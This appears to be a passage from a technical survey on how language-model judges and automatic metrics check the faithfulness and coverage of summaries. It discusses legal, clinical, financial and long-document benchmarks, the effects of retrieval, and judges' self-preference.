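Most of these tests use two labels, so they don't show whether a judge has more trouble with claims that the source contradicts or with claims that it doesn't mention. PARCEL, a legal benchmark from *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), separates these two kinds of claim. It is based on the short explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after citing a case, for example to say what the court held.

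Demir and Canbaz used language models to create the claims:

1. A model extracted more than 700 such explanations from 85 real court briefs. After filtering out quotations and simple factual statements, 180 remained as examples.
2. Using these examples, a model wrote 849 supported claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025.
3. With the full decision in its prompt, the model turned supported claims into contradicted ones. It swapped a name or statute, reversed the outcome, changed a condition, or attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge (or the reverse).
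4. It also wrote claims that the decision neither supports nor contradicts. Some cite a precedent that the decision never mentions, some describe the court as declining to address an argument that doesn't appear in the decision, and some add a plausible detail such as the length of a sentence.

Of the resulting 3,396 claims, a quarter are supported by the decision, half are contradicted by it and a quarter are absent from it. Seven models received one claim at a time with the full text of the decision and chose one of the three labels. The table shows how often each model wrongly labelled a claim as supported.

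| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| All seven | 4.3% | 15.4% |

Every model accepted claims absent from the source more often than claims the source contradicted, though for Gemini 3 Flash the difference was negligible. Llama accounted for much of the average gap. The other six models accepted 9.9% of the absent claims and 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Llama's overall accuracy was still 81%, because it did well on the contradicted claims that make up half the test.

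The difference makes sense, since no single passage shows that a claim is absent. Invented citations were the hardest type, with an average accuracy of 72%, and Llama recognised only 24% of them. Among the contradicted claims, the models did worst on those that attributed a view to the wrong side of the court (86% accuracy). The text contains the view in these cases, so the model has to identify whose view it is.

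The claims are synthetic, so the percentages are limited evidence about real summaries. The accuracy of each label depends on whether the generating model followed its instructions. If the model added a "missing" detail that was actually in the decision, a judge that accepted the claim would be right but scored as wrong. This probably didn't happen often, since only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models. The supported claims may also be unusually easy, as the models rejected only 2.2% of them. Gemini 3 Flash also extracted the example explanations, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with how the claims were written.

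### Reliance on outside knowledge

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of the models got wrong. Some errors came from very small changes to names or procedural details, but in others the models seemed to rely on legal knowledge that the decision didn't provide. For example, one decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim describes the case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. That accurately describes the offence, but the decision never uses those words. PARCEL labels the claim absent, but many of the models labelled it supported.

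The label is defensible but harsh. The section number identifies the offence only to someone who knows the statute, so the claim belongs in Ding and colleagues' Out-Dependent class. But a New York lawyer would accept the claim as a plain-language restatement, and it would mislead nobody, so counting it as the same kind of error as an invented precedent overstates the harm. The strict label is still useful for testing whether a judge relies only on the source, because a judge that fills in a statute's meaning from memory might do the same when its memory is wrong or the law has changed. A separate label would be fairer than either of the available ones. In any case, 27 claims are too few to account for most of the false acceptances in PARCEL.

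Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested outside knowledge more systematically. They inserted short descriptions of people, places or organisations into correct news summaries. Some descriptions were true but not in the article, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast", and some were false, such as "a city in America". Other summaries had nothing added. Models had to sort 1,336 summaries into these three groups. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.46, while random guessing would score 0.32.

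Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors. In 19, the model had found no problem with the summary because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed the added detail came from the article. Searching the article and a knowledge base separately for evidence on each claim corrected up to 11 of the 19. GPT-4o is an old model, and the inserted descriptions all have the same grammatical form, so the size of the problem may differ in current summaries.

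The same weakness appears in FaithBench, where annotators used the label "Benign" for details that are true but absent from the article. Tamber and colleagues left the 84 summaries with this label out of the accuracy figures because their status is disputable. FaithJudge accepted 50 of them as faithful, which the stricter convention counts as false acceptances. When "Benign" was available as a third label, FaithJudge applied it to only ten of the summaries and still called 51 faithful.

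A judge that accepts true statements missing from the source may be applying a lenient standard rather than ignoring the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested more directly whether judges ignore the source, by changing it to contradict facts in the model's training data.

### What the judge is shown

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, half of them supported, with and without the source document. The judges' balanced accuracies were between 77.5% and 79.5% with the source, but between 56.5% and 58.7% without it, not much better than chance. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did far worse without the source than the cheapest did with it. General knowledge and plausibility therefore contribute little to the accuracy of these verdicts,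 though they can mislead a judge in particular cases.

Outside knowledge can also cause false alarms. In a question-answering test, a judge without the source flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and flag any that differed. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

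Many evaluation sets already include a human-written reference summary, which researchers can also give to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 632 sentences from news summaries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| Article | 76.9% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

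Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article more than doubled its false alarms. It also caught 93% of the errors instead of 84%, but mainly because it flagged more overall. As with ROUGE, a faithful sentence can look wrong because the reference omits what the sentence reports. The judge apparently relied more on the short reference than on the long article. In question answering, where each question had one correct answer, a reference answer improved the verdicts. Two further runs of the reference conditions gave almost the same results for the summaries, but they used the same judge and dataset.

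When the judge was given the source of a different answer, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without a source and 7.5 with the right one. These numbers are high because they combine the complaints from three runs. A search program that fetches irrelevant passages could therefore make a judge worse than it would be with no passages.

The judge may need only a small part of the right source. For 166 answers from RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. With only these sentences, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, presumably because the selection sometimes left out the sentence that supported a claim. This increase was enough to miss the target Kumar and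 colleagues had set. Giving the judge everything except the selected sentences nearly tripled the false alarms. The simplest improvement was to number the source sentences and require a citation for each complaint, which reduced false alarms to 2.88 and lowered recall by only half a point.

Kumar and colleagues designed their experiments around a 1950s theory of control systems and wrote down 83 specific predictions beforehand. They tested 81, of which 32 met the target and 50 at least went in the predicted direction. Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed, but the predictions of large effects, such as the benefit of the source and the harm from a reference summary, held. The results on news summaries and RAGTruth depend on a small language model that decided whether each complaint matched an error marked by annotators. The comparison on LLM-AggreFact doesn't have this weakness,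 because it uses the human labels directly.

### False alarms that were real errors

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found that a judge can be right to flag an error even when the label counts that verdict as a false alarm. For each of 300 questions, they changed one fact wherever it appeared in the supporting passages. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages, and many of their answers repeated the planted error. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

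The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose alterations passed all the quality checks. When an answer repeated the planted error, the judges missed it in 187 of 1,212 verdicts (15%). Models accepted only 4.3% of contradicted claims in PARCEL, but a PARCEL judge checks one short claim, while these judges had to find the error in a whole answer.

The judges also raised 209 apparent false alarms by flagging answers that had avoided the planted error. One reviewer examined 25 of them and found that 22 correctly detected some other error. Two more had the wrong label, one was unclear and none was a genuine false alarm. In one case, the answer avoided a planted error about the US financial regulator, the SEC, but wrongly linked a lease-accounting rule to recent SEC changes, when the passages attributed the rule to a different body.

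The mismatch arose because the labels recorded only whether an answer contained the planted error, while the judges had to report any error. The same problem can affect any benchmark that plants mistakes in model-written text and assumes the rest is correct. Selvam and Ghosh estimate that up to 12% of the apparent false alarms could still be genuine, because the sample was small. That estimate is uncertain, since they chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer and only one person reviewed them.

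Expert labels can be unreliable. In *DeepFact*, Huang (2026) had specialists with PhD-level knowledge check claims from AI-written research reports. Working without help, they were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. In later rounds, an automatic checker that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and an expert decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Claims in research reports are harder to check than a summary of one document, but the improvement suggests that experts are better at settling a specific dispute than at labelling from scratch.

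### Do judges favour their own model family?

Researchers have found that language models tend to prefer their own text when asked which of two answers is better. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a judge may also give higher scores to responses from its own model family, so it could be too lenient towards that family's summaries. FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard for answers based on long documents, therefore combines the scores of several judges.

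The evidence that judges favor their own output is weaker when the judge has a source to check against. Selvam and Ghosh cite Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues (2025), who found no significant self-preference in question answering based on supplied facts. Tamber and colleagues compared the model rankings produced by three judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini, while o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked it first.

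A judge may rank its own family's summaries higher simply because they are better, so rankings can't show whether it is biased. Selvam and Ghosh instead compare different judges' verdicts on the same answer. For each answer, they take the flagging rate of the judge that wrote it and subtract the average rate of the other two judges. On answers with the planted error, the difference was -0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval -2.7 to +1.7), so the judges were about as likely to catch a planted error in their own answers as in those of other models. Gemini's own difference was +6.0 points, but this reflects its general strictness, since it caught more errors than the other judges in every model's answers.

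On answers without the planted error, judges flagged their own model's work 4.3 points less often than the other judges did (interval 2.0 to 6.6). Selvam and Ghosh don't count this as leniency, because the labels for these answers don't record other errors. But their own review of a sample of flags suggests that it is. If most of the flags on these answers are correct, a judge that raises fewer of them is probably missing real errors in its own model's work. The sample is too small to be sure.

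The two results are compatible. The planted errors came from altered passages, so the model that wrote the answer was not especially likely to rate them as true. The other errors were the model's own, and a judge with the same knowledge and assumptions may be just as prone to them. Summaries contain this second kind of error, so a judge from a different model family is safer.

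## What changes when the source is long or scattered over many documents?

The pump log is a few lines long, so a judge can read all of it before every verdict. Many real sources are far longer. A patient's medical record can contain hundreds or thousands of notes, and Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* that many records are too long for a language model to take in at once. A checker must then read the source in pieces or search it for passages that bear on each claim.

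### Reading everything or searching

Even when the whole source fits in the judge's context window, reading it again for every claim takes a lot of computation. The financial reports in the *LOOMSUM* experiments (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) average about 35,000 tokens. Checking 50 claims separately against a report of that length means processing 1.75 million tokens, while retrieving 2,000 tokens of passages per claim would reduce that to 100,000. Checking all 50 claims in one call also takes less computation, but the judge then has to look for evidence on all of them at once. Long inputs can also make the judge less accurate. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that models use a long text unevenly and make more factual errors when the relevant evidence is in the middle.

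Searching avoids these problems but adds a new kind of mistake. If the search misses the passage that supports a claim, the judge gets the same text it would get if the passage didn't exist. Suppose 95 of a summary's 100 claims are supported, and the search finds the necessary passage for 90% of those. A perfect judge would then accept about 86 claims. The measured support rate would be about nine points too low, and about two thirds of the rejected claims would be supported by the source.

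A missed passage can also cause a false acceptance. If one entry in the pump log gives a cause for the stoppage and a later entry withdraws it, a search that finds only the earlier entry will make the withdrawn cause look supported. Some claims have no single supporting passage. "The pump did not stop again in March" depends on all the March entries, so a judge that sees only a handful of them can't confirm it.

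### VeriFact

The most detailed test of this approach, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), checked accounts of hospital stays against the patients' records. It covered 100 patients from a public database of intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two versions of the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A clinician had written one at the time, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other from the notes. The source record was every note except the discharge summary.

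Chung and colleagues split the two versions into 13,290 statements, of which 4,182 were whole sentences and 9,108 were atomic claims. VeriFact checks a statement as follows:

1. A program splits the patient's notes into sentences or atomic claims, called facts, and stores them in a database.
2. A hybrid search looks for facts with a similar meaning to the statement and for facts that share its words, then merges the two lists.
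3. Another model, the reranker, reads the statement alongside each of these facts and moves the most relevant ones to the top.
4. The judge receives the top 5, 10, 25 or 50 facts, with details of the notes they came from.
5. The judge labels the statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.

"Not Supported" covers statements that the notes contradict or only partly support, and "Not Addressed" covers statements that they don't mention.

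One of the model-written summaries describes a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact labeled 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported. It rejected the claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since according to the nursing notes they did it for a procedure. This catch is useful because the intubation and the worsening shock are both in the record, and only the stated reason is wrong.

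The judge also rejected the claim that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the facts it had received didn't mention the condition, although they described extensive heart problems. Somebody would have to search the notes again to find out whether the diagnosis is missing from them or the first search failed to find it.

On the model-written summaries, VeriFact's best configurations matched the clinicians' consensus label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. Chung and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, in which the best agreement is 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). Their dataset page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), gives a slightly smaller total of 13,070 statements and lists judges from several newer model families.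 The detailed figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

### Clinicians disagree about what the record doesn't support

Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, using a searchable PDF of the notes. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the consensus. For 478 statements, all three chose different labels, and additional clinicians decided the label.

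The table shows how often two clinicians gave a statement the same label. Each of the lower rows includes only statements for which at least one of the three clinicians chose that row's label.

| Statements | Model-written, atomic claims | Model-written, sentences | Human-written, atomic claims | Human-written, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| At least one "Supported" | 88.7% | 84.9% | 75.5% | 65.8% |
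| At least one "Not Supported" | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| At least one "Not Addressed" | 31.1% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

When at least one clinician chose a negative label, agreement was only about 31% to 51%. Part of this drop comes from how statements were selected for each row. If one of three clinicians picks "Not Supported" by mistake, the statement enters the third row with an agreement of 33%, because only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees. When nearly all statements are supported, these mistakes can easily outnumber the statements that are actually unsupported.

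An agreement close to 33% means that the clinicians rarely rejected a statement unanimously. Allowing for the 478 three-way splits, all three chose "Not Supported" for fewer than one in ten of the statements for which any of them did. For some of the other statements, they may have agreed that the statement failed and differed only over which negative label to use. The figures are still worrying, because a checker's main purpose is to find unsupported claims, and the human labels used to judge it are least consistent on those claims.

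Clinicians may disagree more here than annotators of short articles because they, like the program, have to search for the relevant note, and one may find it while another misses it. Chung and colleagues didn't separate missed notes from differences in judgement, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The preprint concludes that VeriFact probably exceeds the average clinician, because its 92.7% agreement with the clinicians' majority vote is higher than the clinicians' 88.5% agreement with each other. This comparison favours VeriFact, because a majority vote is more reliable than any one voter. If clinicians agree with one another on 88.5% of atomic claims, each agrees with the majority on about 94%, compared with VeriFact's 88.8%. On sentences, the same calculation gives about 92% for a clinician, about the same as VeriFact. These estimates are somewhat too high, since each clinician's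 own vote counts towards the majority. A fair test would compare VeriFact and a fourth clinician with the same three clinicians.

These figures also all measure plain agreement, which is easier to achieve when most statements are supported, as they are in the model-written summaries. In one of its best configurations, VeriFact never labelled a sentence from those summaries "Not Addressed". It recognises supported statements well but often confuses the two negative labels.

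### How much to retrieve, and in what form

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting. Most statements got the same label whether the judge was given five facts or 50. When adding facts changed a label, the new label usually matched the clinicians'. Agreement was still improving at 50 facts, the most the hardware could handle. Reranking also helped, as did searching all of a patient's admissions instead of only the latest.

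With the short sources that Kumar and colleagues used, their judge found nearly as many errors when given three sentences per claim as when given the whole source, although the selection increased false alarms. In a patient's record, by contrast, many notes describe the same problem in similar words, so the note that settles a claim may be far down the list. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but reworded copies can still take up places on the list.

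Beyond some point, giving a judge more evidence can make its scoring worse. *AI Verifying AI* (2026), a blog digest of the published study, reports that results were best with 100 sentences from the record, and that small judges got worse when they received too many. If that is right, the best number depends on the judge, and a team that changes its judge should test the number again.

The comparison of sentences with atomic claims is harder to interpret. Agreement was higher for sentences (92.7% against 88.8%), but the preprint always split the summary and the record into the same kind of unit. A sentence contains about 2.2 times as much information as an atomic claim, so a judge given 50 sentences from the record has more than twice the evidence of a judge given 50 atomic claims. The higher agreement may therefore come from the extra evidence rather than the size of the statement being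 checked.

Whole sentences also caused problems as statements to check. Clinicians agreed on them less often, partly because one sentence can contain both a supported claim and an unsupported one. Of the sentences from the human-written summaries, 19.8% were instructions, questions, fragments or phrases with no clear subject, rather than proper statements. Only 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same summaries had this problem, because the language model had rewritten the fragments as full statements.

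Splitting a summary into atomic claims can also produce a claim the summary didn't make. One summary listed several tests, "including a chest X-ray, ECG, CT scans, and a transthoracic echocardiogram", and reported that they showed no sign of three conditions, among them orbital cellulitis. The splitter produced the claim that the echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis, but the summary had only grouped the tests and their results. No doctor would write this claim, because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye.

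This is the same fault as pairing every person with every part in a list of repairs, but it has a further consequence in VeriFact, which can split the record as well as the summary. A bad split of the summary usually produces a claim that the record doesn't support, whereas a bad split of the record puts a false fact into the database, where it can make a false claim look supported. *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems, found large differences in how well models split text. Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and was inconsistent.

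It therefore seems sensible to split the summary into atomic claims but leave the record in sentences, because sentences keep times and causes attached to events. *AI Verifying AI* reports that the published study reached the same conclusion.

### When the record is incomplete, wrong or inconsistent

A perfect search and a perfect judge could still reject a true claim, because whoever wrote the summary may know things that the record doesn't contain. For example, the human-written hospital summaries came from people who had talked to the patients and could read notes from other wards and from outpatient clinics, but the database covers mainly intensive care, radiology and cardiology. VeriFact matched the clinicians on only about 79% of the statements in these summaries, even with the two negative labels merged. With three labels, agreement was 10 to 15 points lower.

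The same thing could happen when a doctor improves a model's draft. If she adds something the patient told her that morning, the support rate falls even though the summary is better. New patients are an extreme case, since a hospital that hasn't imported their earlier records has almost nothing to check a summary against. A low score may then reflect gaps in the record more than the quality of the summary, so a claim marked "Not Addressed" should be checked with the author rather than deleted automatically.

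Chung and colleagues mention that records also contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text that clinicians copy from one note to the next. VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. A wrong diagnosis that appears in ten notes gives the judge ten apparent pieces of evidence, even if nine of those notes only repeat the first.

Corrections don't remove the problem, because the older notes stay in the database. Suppose the pump log has a further entry for 8 March: "Second inspection moved to 12 March." The summary's claim that the inspection is set for 12 March was contradicted before. Now it is supported (D ⊨ s) if we rely on the later entry and contradicted (D ⊨ ¬s) if we rely on the earlier one. The verdict depends on which entry the search finds or, if it finds both, on how the judge resolves the conflict.

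When two entries in a record conflict, a person would use the later one, but VeriFact's judge may not do this reliably. Chung and colleagues tried listing the facts by relevance, with dates and times, or with the time before discharge, and found no clear advantage for any format. They suggest that the judge made little use of the timing information, though it may also be that few of the statements depended on it. A checker for records that change should at least have a rule for which entry counts when two conflict, and retrieve later entries about the same event.

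Picking the latest entry isn't always right either. Two doctors may disagree about a diagnosis, and a summary that gives only one opinion is misleading even if a note supports that opinion. Verma and colleagues designed their summaries of heart-failure patients to point out such inconsistencies. Eight physicians used the summaries to answer questions about patients, then rated the summaries. They rated 93.1% of them at least somewhat useful clinically, but only 62.1% of them as effective at showing ambiguous or inconsistent information.

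### Testing the metrics on long documents

VeriFact was built for long records, but people also apply metrics designed for news articles to much longer sources. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six of them: AlignScore, MiniCheck, both versions of SummaC, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source. UniEval is a model trained to rate a text by answering questions about its qualities.

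The summaries, described in the paper as human-written, covered science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and groups of computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. For each summary sentence, a program retrieved the most similar source sentences and added w neighbouring sentences on each side. As in AlignScore's own method, each summary sentence was given its highest score against any of these passages, and the summary's score was the average over its sentences. The next table shows how the average score of the same summaries changed when the program added two neighbours on each side (w = 2) instead of none (w = 0).

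| Metric | Stories | Court judgments | Computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| UniEval | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

AlignScore's result for the court judgments rose by 0.28 although the summaries and sources stayed the same, so many of the low scores must have come from missing context. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, but it would be surprising if only a tenth of what people wrote about the stories were faithful. A support rate for a long document means little without the retrieval settings.

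Taking the largest score also works poorly when a record contradicts itself, because one outdated passage is enough to support a sentence no matter how many later passages conflict with it.

Mujahid and colleagues then had GPT-4o edit the summaries in seven ways that should leave their faithfulness unchanged. The model paraphrased them, simplified their sentences, replaced words with synonyms, narrowed their vocabulary, shortened them, inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, or rephrased statements as equivalent negatives (for example, "expensive" as "not inexpensive"). A good metric should give nearly the same score before and after.

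MiniCheck's scores changed least after the edits. AlignScore's dropped sharply on the court judgments after paraphrasing, shortening or negation, and BARTScore's fell on those judgments after almost every edit. Scores from both versions of SummaC changed moderately. Legal text caused the most trouble overall, perhaps because its sentences are long and its terms have few exact synonyms.

UniEval's scores fell on the negated summaries in all three collections, and MiniCheck also had difficulty with them, especially on the judgments. This part of the test is unreliable because some of the edits changed the meaning. In the paper's example, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited version says that they do not. A metric should score the edited version lower. An automatic check also found more contradictions in the negated summaries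 than in the others. Mujahid and colleagues attribute these to the check processing sentences one by one, but the example shows that at least some were real.

They also examined claims whose content overlaps with many parts of the source. For each summary sentence, they calculated its average similarity to all n sentences of the document, where e stands for the numerical representation of a sentence and cos for the cosine similarity between two of them:

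Sim(s, D) = (cos(e_s, e₁) + … + cos(e_s, eₙ)) / n

A broad claim such as "the court found the procedure unfair" would tend to have a high similarity, and a claim about one date a low one. On the court judgments, scores fell steadily as this similarity rose. The pattern was similar but weaker on the stories. AlignScore and BARTScore declined most, while MiniCheck and UniEval were steadier. On the computer science papers, many scores rose instead, possibly because several papers repeated the same point and any one of them could support it.

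Mujahid and colleagues conclude that the metrics are less reliable when the evidence is spread out. This fits how the score works, since it never combines two distant passages. But broad claims may also be wrong more often because they require more interpretation, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations without human labels. High similarity is only a rough sign that a claim needs several passages.

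### Numbers in tables and explanations in text

Evidence can be scattered across formats as well as pages. In a financial report, for example, a table gives the figures and a passage many pages away explains them. Zhou and colleagues describe an error in which a summary combines a correct figure with an explanation found in the report, but the report doesn't connect the two.

Suppose a plant's annual report has a table showing 110 minutes of downtime in March and a paragraph about staff shortages that delayed repairs in April. The summary states that staff shortages caused 110 minutes of downtime in March. If a splitter splits this into "downtime in March was 110 minutes" and "staff shortages delayed repairs", the report supports both claims, and the scorer never checks the false causal link.

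Zhou and colleagues' metric, Table-Grounded Faithfulness, keeps a figure and its explanation in one claim. OpenAI's o3-mini rates the claim from 1 to 5 on up to three questions, and the program converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. N is the support for the number, including its unit and period, A is the support for the explanation, and R is the support for the link between them. A claim that contains only a number scores N, and one that contains only an explanation scores A. For a claim that combines them:

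Score = the smallest of N, A and R

The claim about the staff shortages might get N = 1, A = 1 and R = 0. Its score is 0, whereas averaging the three values would give 0.67. The summary's score is the mean of its claims' scores.

Three annotators rated samples of 139 to 171 claims on each question. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and theirs was 0.63 for links, 0.52 for numbers and 0.31 for explanations. On links, AlignScore and SummaC scores matched the annotators' ratings much less closely. One earlier method scored 95 out of 100 on AlignScore for summaries of companies' results, but 64 on the new metric. The annotators' ratings of links suggest that AlignScore doesn't detect a real problem, but the judge's weak correlation with them on explanations means that the 64 isn't precise either.

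The extra detail is expensive because the judge rates every claim three times. On the reports about companies' results, this cost $0.35 per summary, while generating the summary cost less than two cents.

For claims that depend only on a table, a database query can replace the search for passages. *DOSSIER*, a system for checking claims against medical records, uses a language model to turn each claim into a query over tables of vital signs, medications and laboratory results. A claim that a patient's heart rate never exceeded 120 would become a request for all readings above 120. The query covers every row, so it can confirm a "never" or a "highest" that a sample of passages can't. The language model receives the claim and the structure of the tables, but not the patient data in them. The main risk is a query that doesn't match the claim, such as one that covers the wrong dates. A doctor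 can look for such mistakes in the rows it returns, without knowing the query language.

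## What does a perfect score fail to tell about a summary?

A summary can get full marks for faithfulness and still leave out the most important fact in its source. Suppose that a better model summarises the pump log like this:

> The pump stopped on 3 March. Ruiz replaced the seal, and the pump was running again in just under two hours. The second inspection is set for 10 March.

The log supports all four claims, so the support rate is 1 and the summary passes the strict rule. But the summary omits the log's statement that nobody has established the cause. A manager who reads only the summary will probably assume that the seal was the problem and that Ruiz has fixed it, when the pump could stop again for the same unknown reason.

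A more accurate judge wouldn't help. An omitted fact produces no claim, so it gets no verdict and can't lower the score.

### Checking from the source to the summary

To find omissions, a program has to work in the other direction. It starts with a list of the important content in the source and checks whether the summary contains each item:

Coverage = important items in the summary / all important items

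QuestEval did this in 2021 with questions written from the source. Two later methods use language models for every step, one with statements and the other with questions.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) checks summaries for key facts, which are short sentences that each give one important piece of information. A language model receives the key facts and the summary's numbered sentences, and identifies which sentences, if any, imply each key fact. The share of key facts with a match is the coverage score, which Song and colleagues call completeness. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact. In their example, a three-sentence summary contains three of four key facts (75% completeness), and two of its sentences match a key fact (67% conciseness). Only one sentence is free of factual errors, so the summary's faithfulness is 33%.

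Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use questions instead:

1. A language model reads the source and writes 6 to 12 questions about its key information, with answers. The questions include "how" and "why" as well as names and dates, and the model ranks them by importance.
2. The model tries to answer each question from the summary alone. If the summary doesn't contain enough information, it returns "UNANSWERABLE".
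3. The coverage score is the number of answered questions divided by the number of questions. An evaluator can also calculate it for only the highest-ranked questions.

The next table shows how both methods score the new pump summary and the earlier one, which blamed a worn seal and gave the wrong inspection date. The five key facts are that the pump stopped on 3 March, Ruiz replaced the seal, the pump was down for just under two hours, nobody has established the cause, and the second inspection is set for 10 March. The five questions cover the same facts.

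| Summary | Claims supported | Key facts contained | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier summary, with a false cause and date | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| New summary, with no mention of the cause | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

LongSumEval's coverage score counts wrong answers, so the earlier summary is treated as answering every question. Its answer to "What caused the stoppage?" is "a worn seal", which is wrong but still counts. A separate consistency score, which works much like QAGS, should catch the mistake. FineSurE's completeness score is stricter, because a summary with the wrong date doesn't imply the key fact about the inspection. But a reader can't tell from that score whether the summary left the date out or got it wrong.

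Neither kind of coverage score replaces a check of the summary's claims. A summary could contain all five key facts and also say, without support from the source, that the pump is ten years old. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which describes FineSurE's completeness and conciseness scores, notes that these scores don't directly assess faithfulness.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their coverage scores with human ratings on five datasets. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation ranged from 0.26 on Reddit posts to 0.74 on patents. On government reports it was 0.52, while QuestEval's was −0.36, so QuestEval tended to score summaries higher when people rated them lower. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation was only 0.09 on Reddit posts and 0.24 on government reports. The patent result is weaker evidence than it seems because that dataset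 covers only six summarisation models. On the news, science and government datasets, people rated relevance, which isn't quite the same as coverage.

The list of unanswered questions may be more useful than the score. With 6 to 12 questions, each unanswered one lowers coverage by 8 to 17 points, but an editor can't tell from the score what to add. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model revise each summary using its unanswered questions. Average coverage of the patents rose from 0.55 to 0.77. On scientific papers, coverage rose by 10% but consistency fell by 6%, so adding the missing content may have introduced new errors. The same question-answering program guided the revisions and measured the results, so the measured gains in coverage are probably larger than a human reader would find.

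### Who decides what is important?

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing information. Someone therefore has to decide what the reader needs in order to measure coverage.

The right coverage score for a summary depends on what the reader needs from the pump log. A shift supervisor may want to know when the pump stopped, who repaired it and whether it is running again. The new summary answers all three questions, so its coverage for the supervisor is 1. An engineer may only want to know the cause and the date of the next inspection. The same summary answers only one of these, so its coverage for the engineer is 0.5.

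Song and colleagues argue that people are best suited to write the key facts because they know the priorities of a field such as medicine or sales. Without human-written key facts, FineSurE can derive them from a reference summary or have a language model extract them. Anything the reference summary omits then counts as unimportant, which was also a problem with older metrics. A language model may miss the same facts as the model that wrote the summary. "Cause not established" is easy to miss because it is about something unknown. If the model left it off the list, the new summary would contain all four key facts on the list.

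Once the key facts are listed, people agree fairly well on which ones a summary includes. Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on 2,500 news summaries in which three annotators had marked whether each key fact was present. The annotators' agreement was 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the annotators of factual errors in another set of news summaries. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different statistics, but it suggests that the main difficulty is choosing the key facts, which people can do before they see any summaries.

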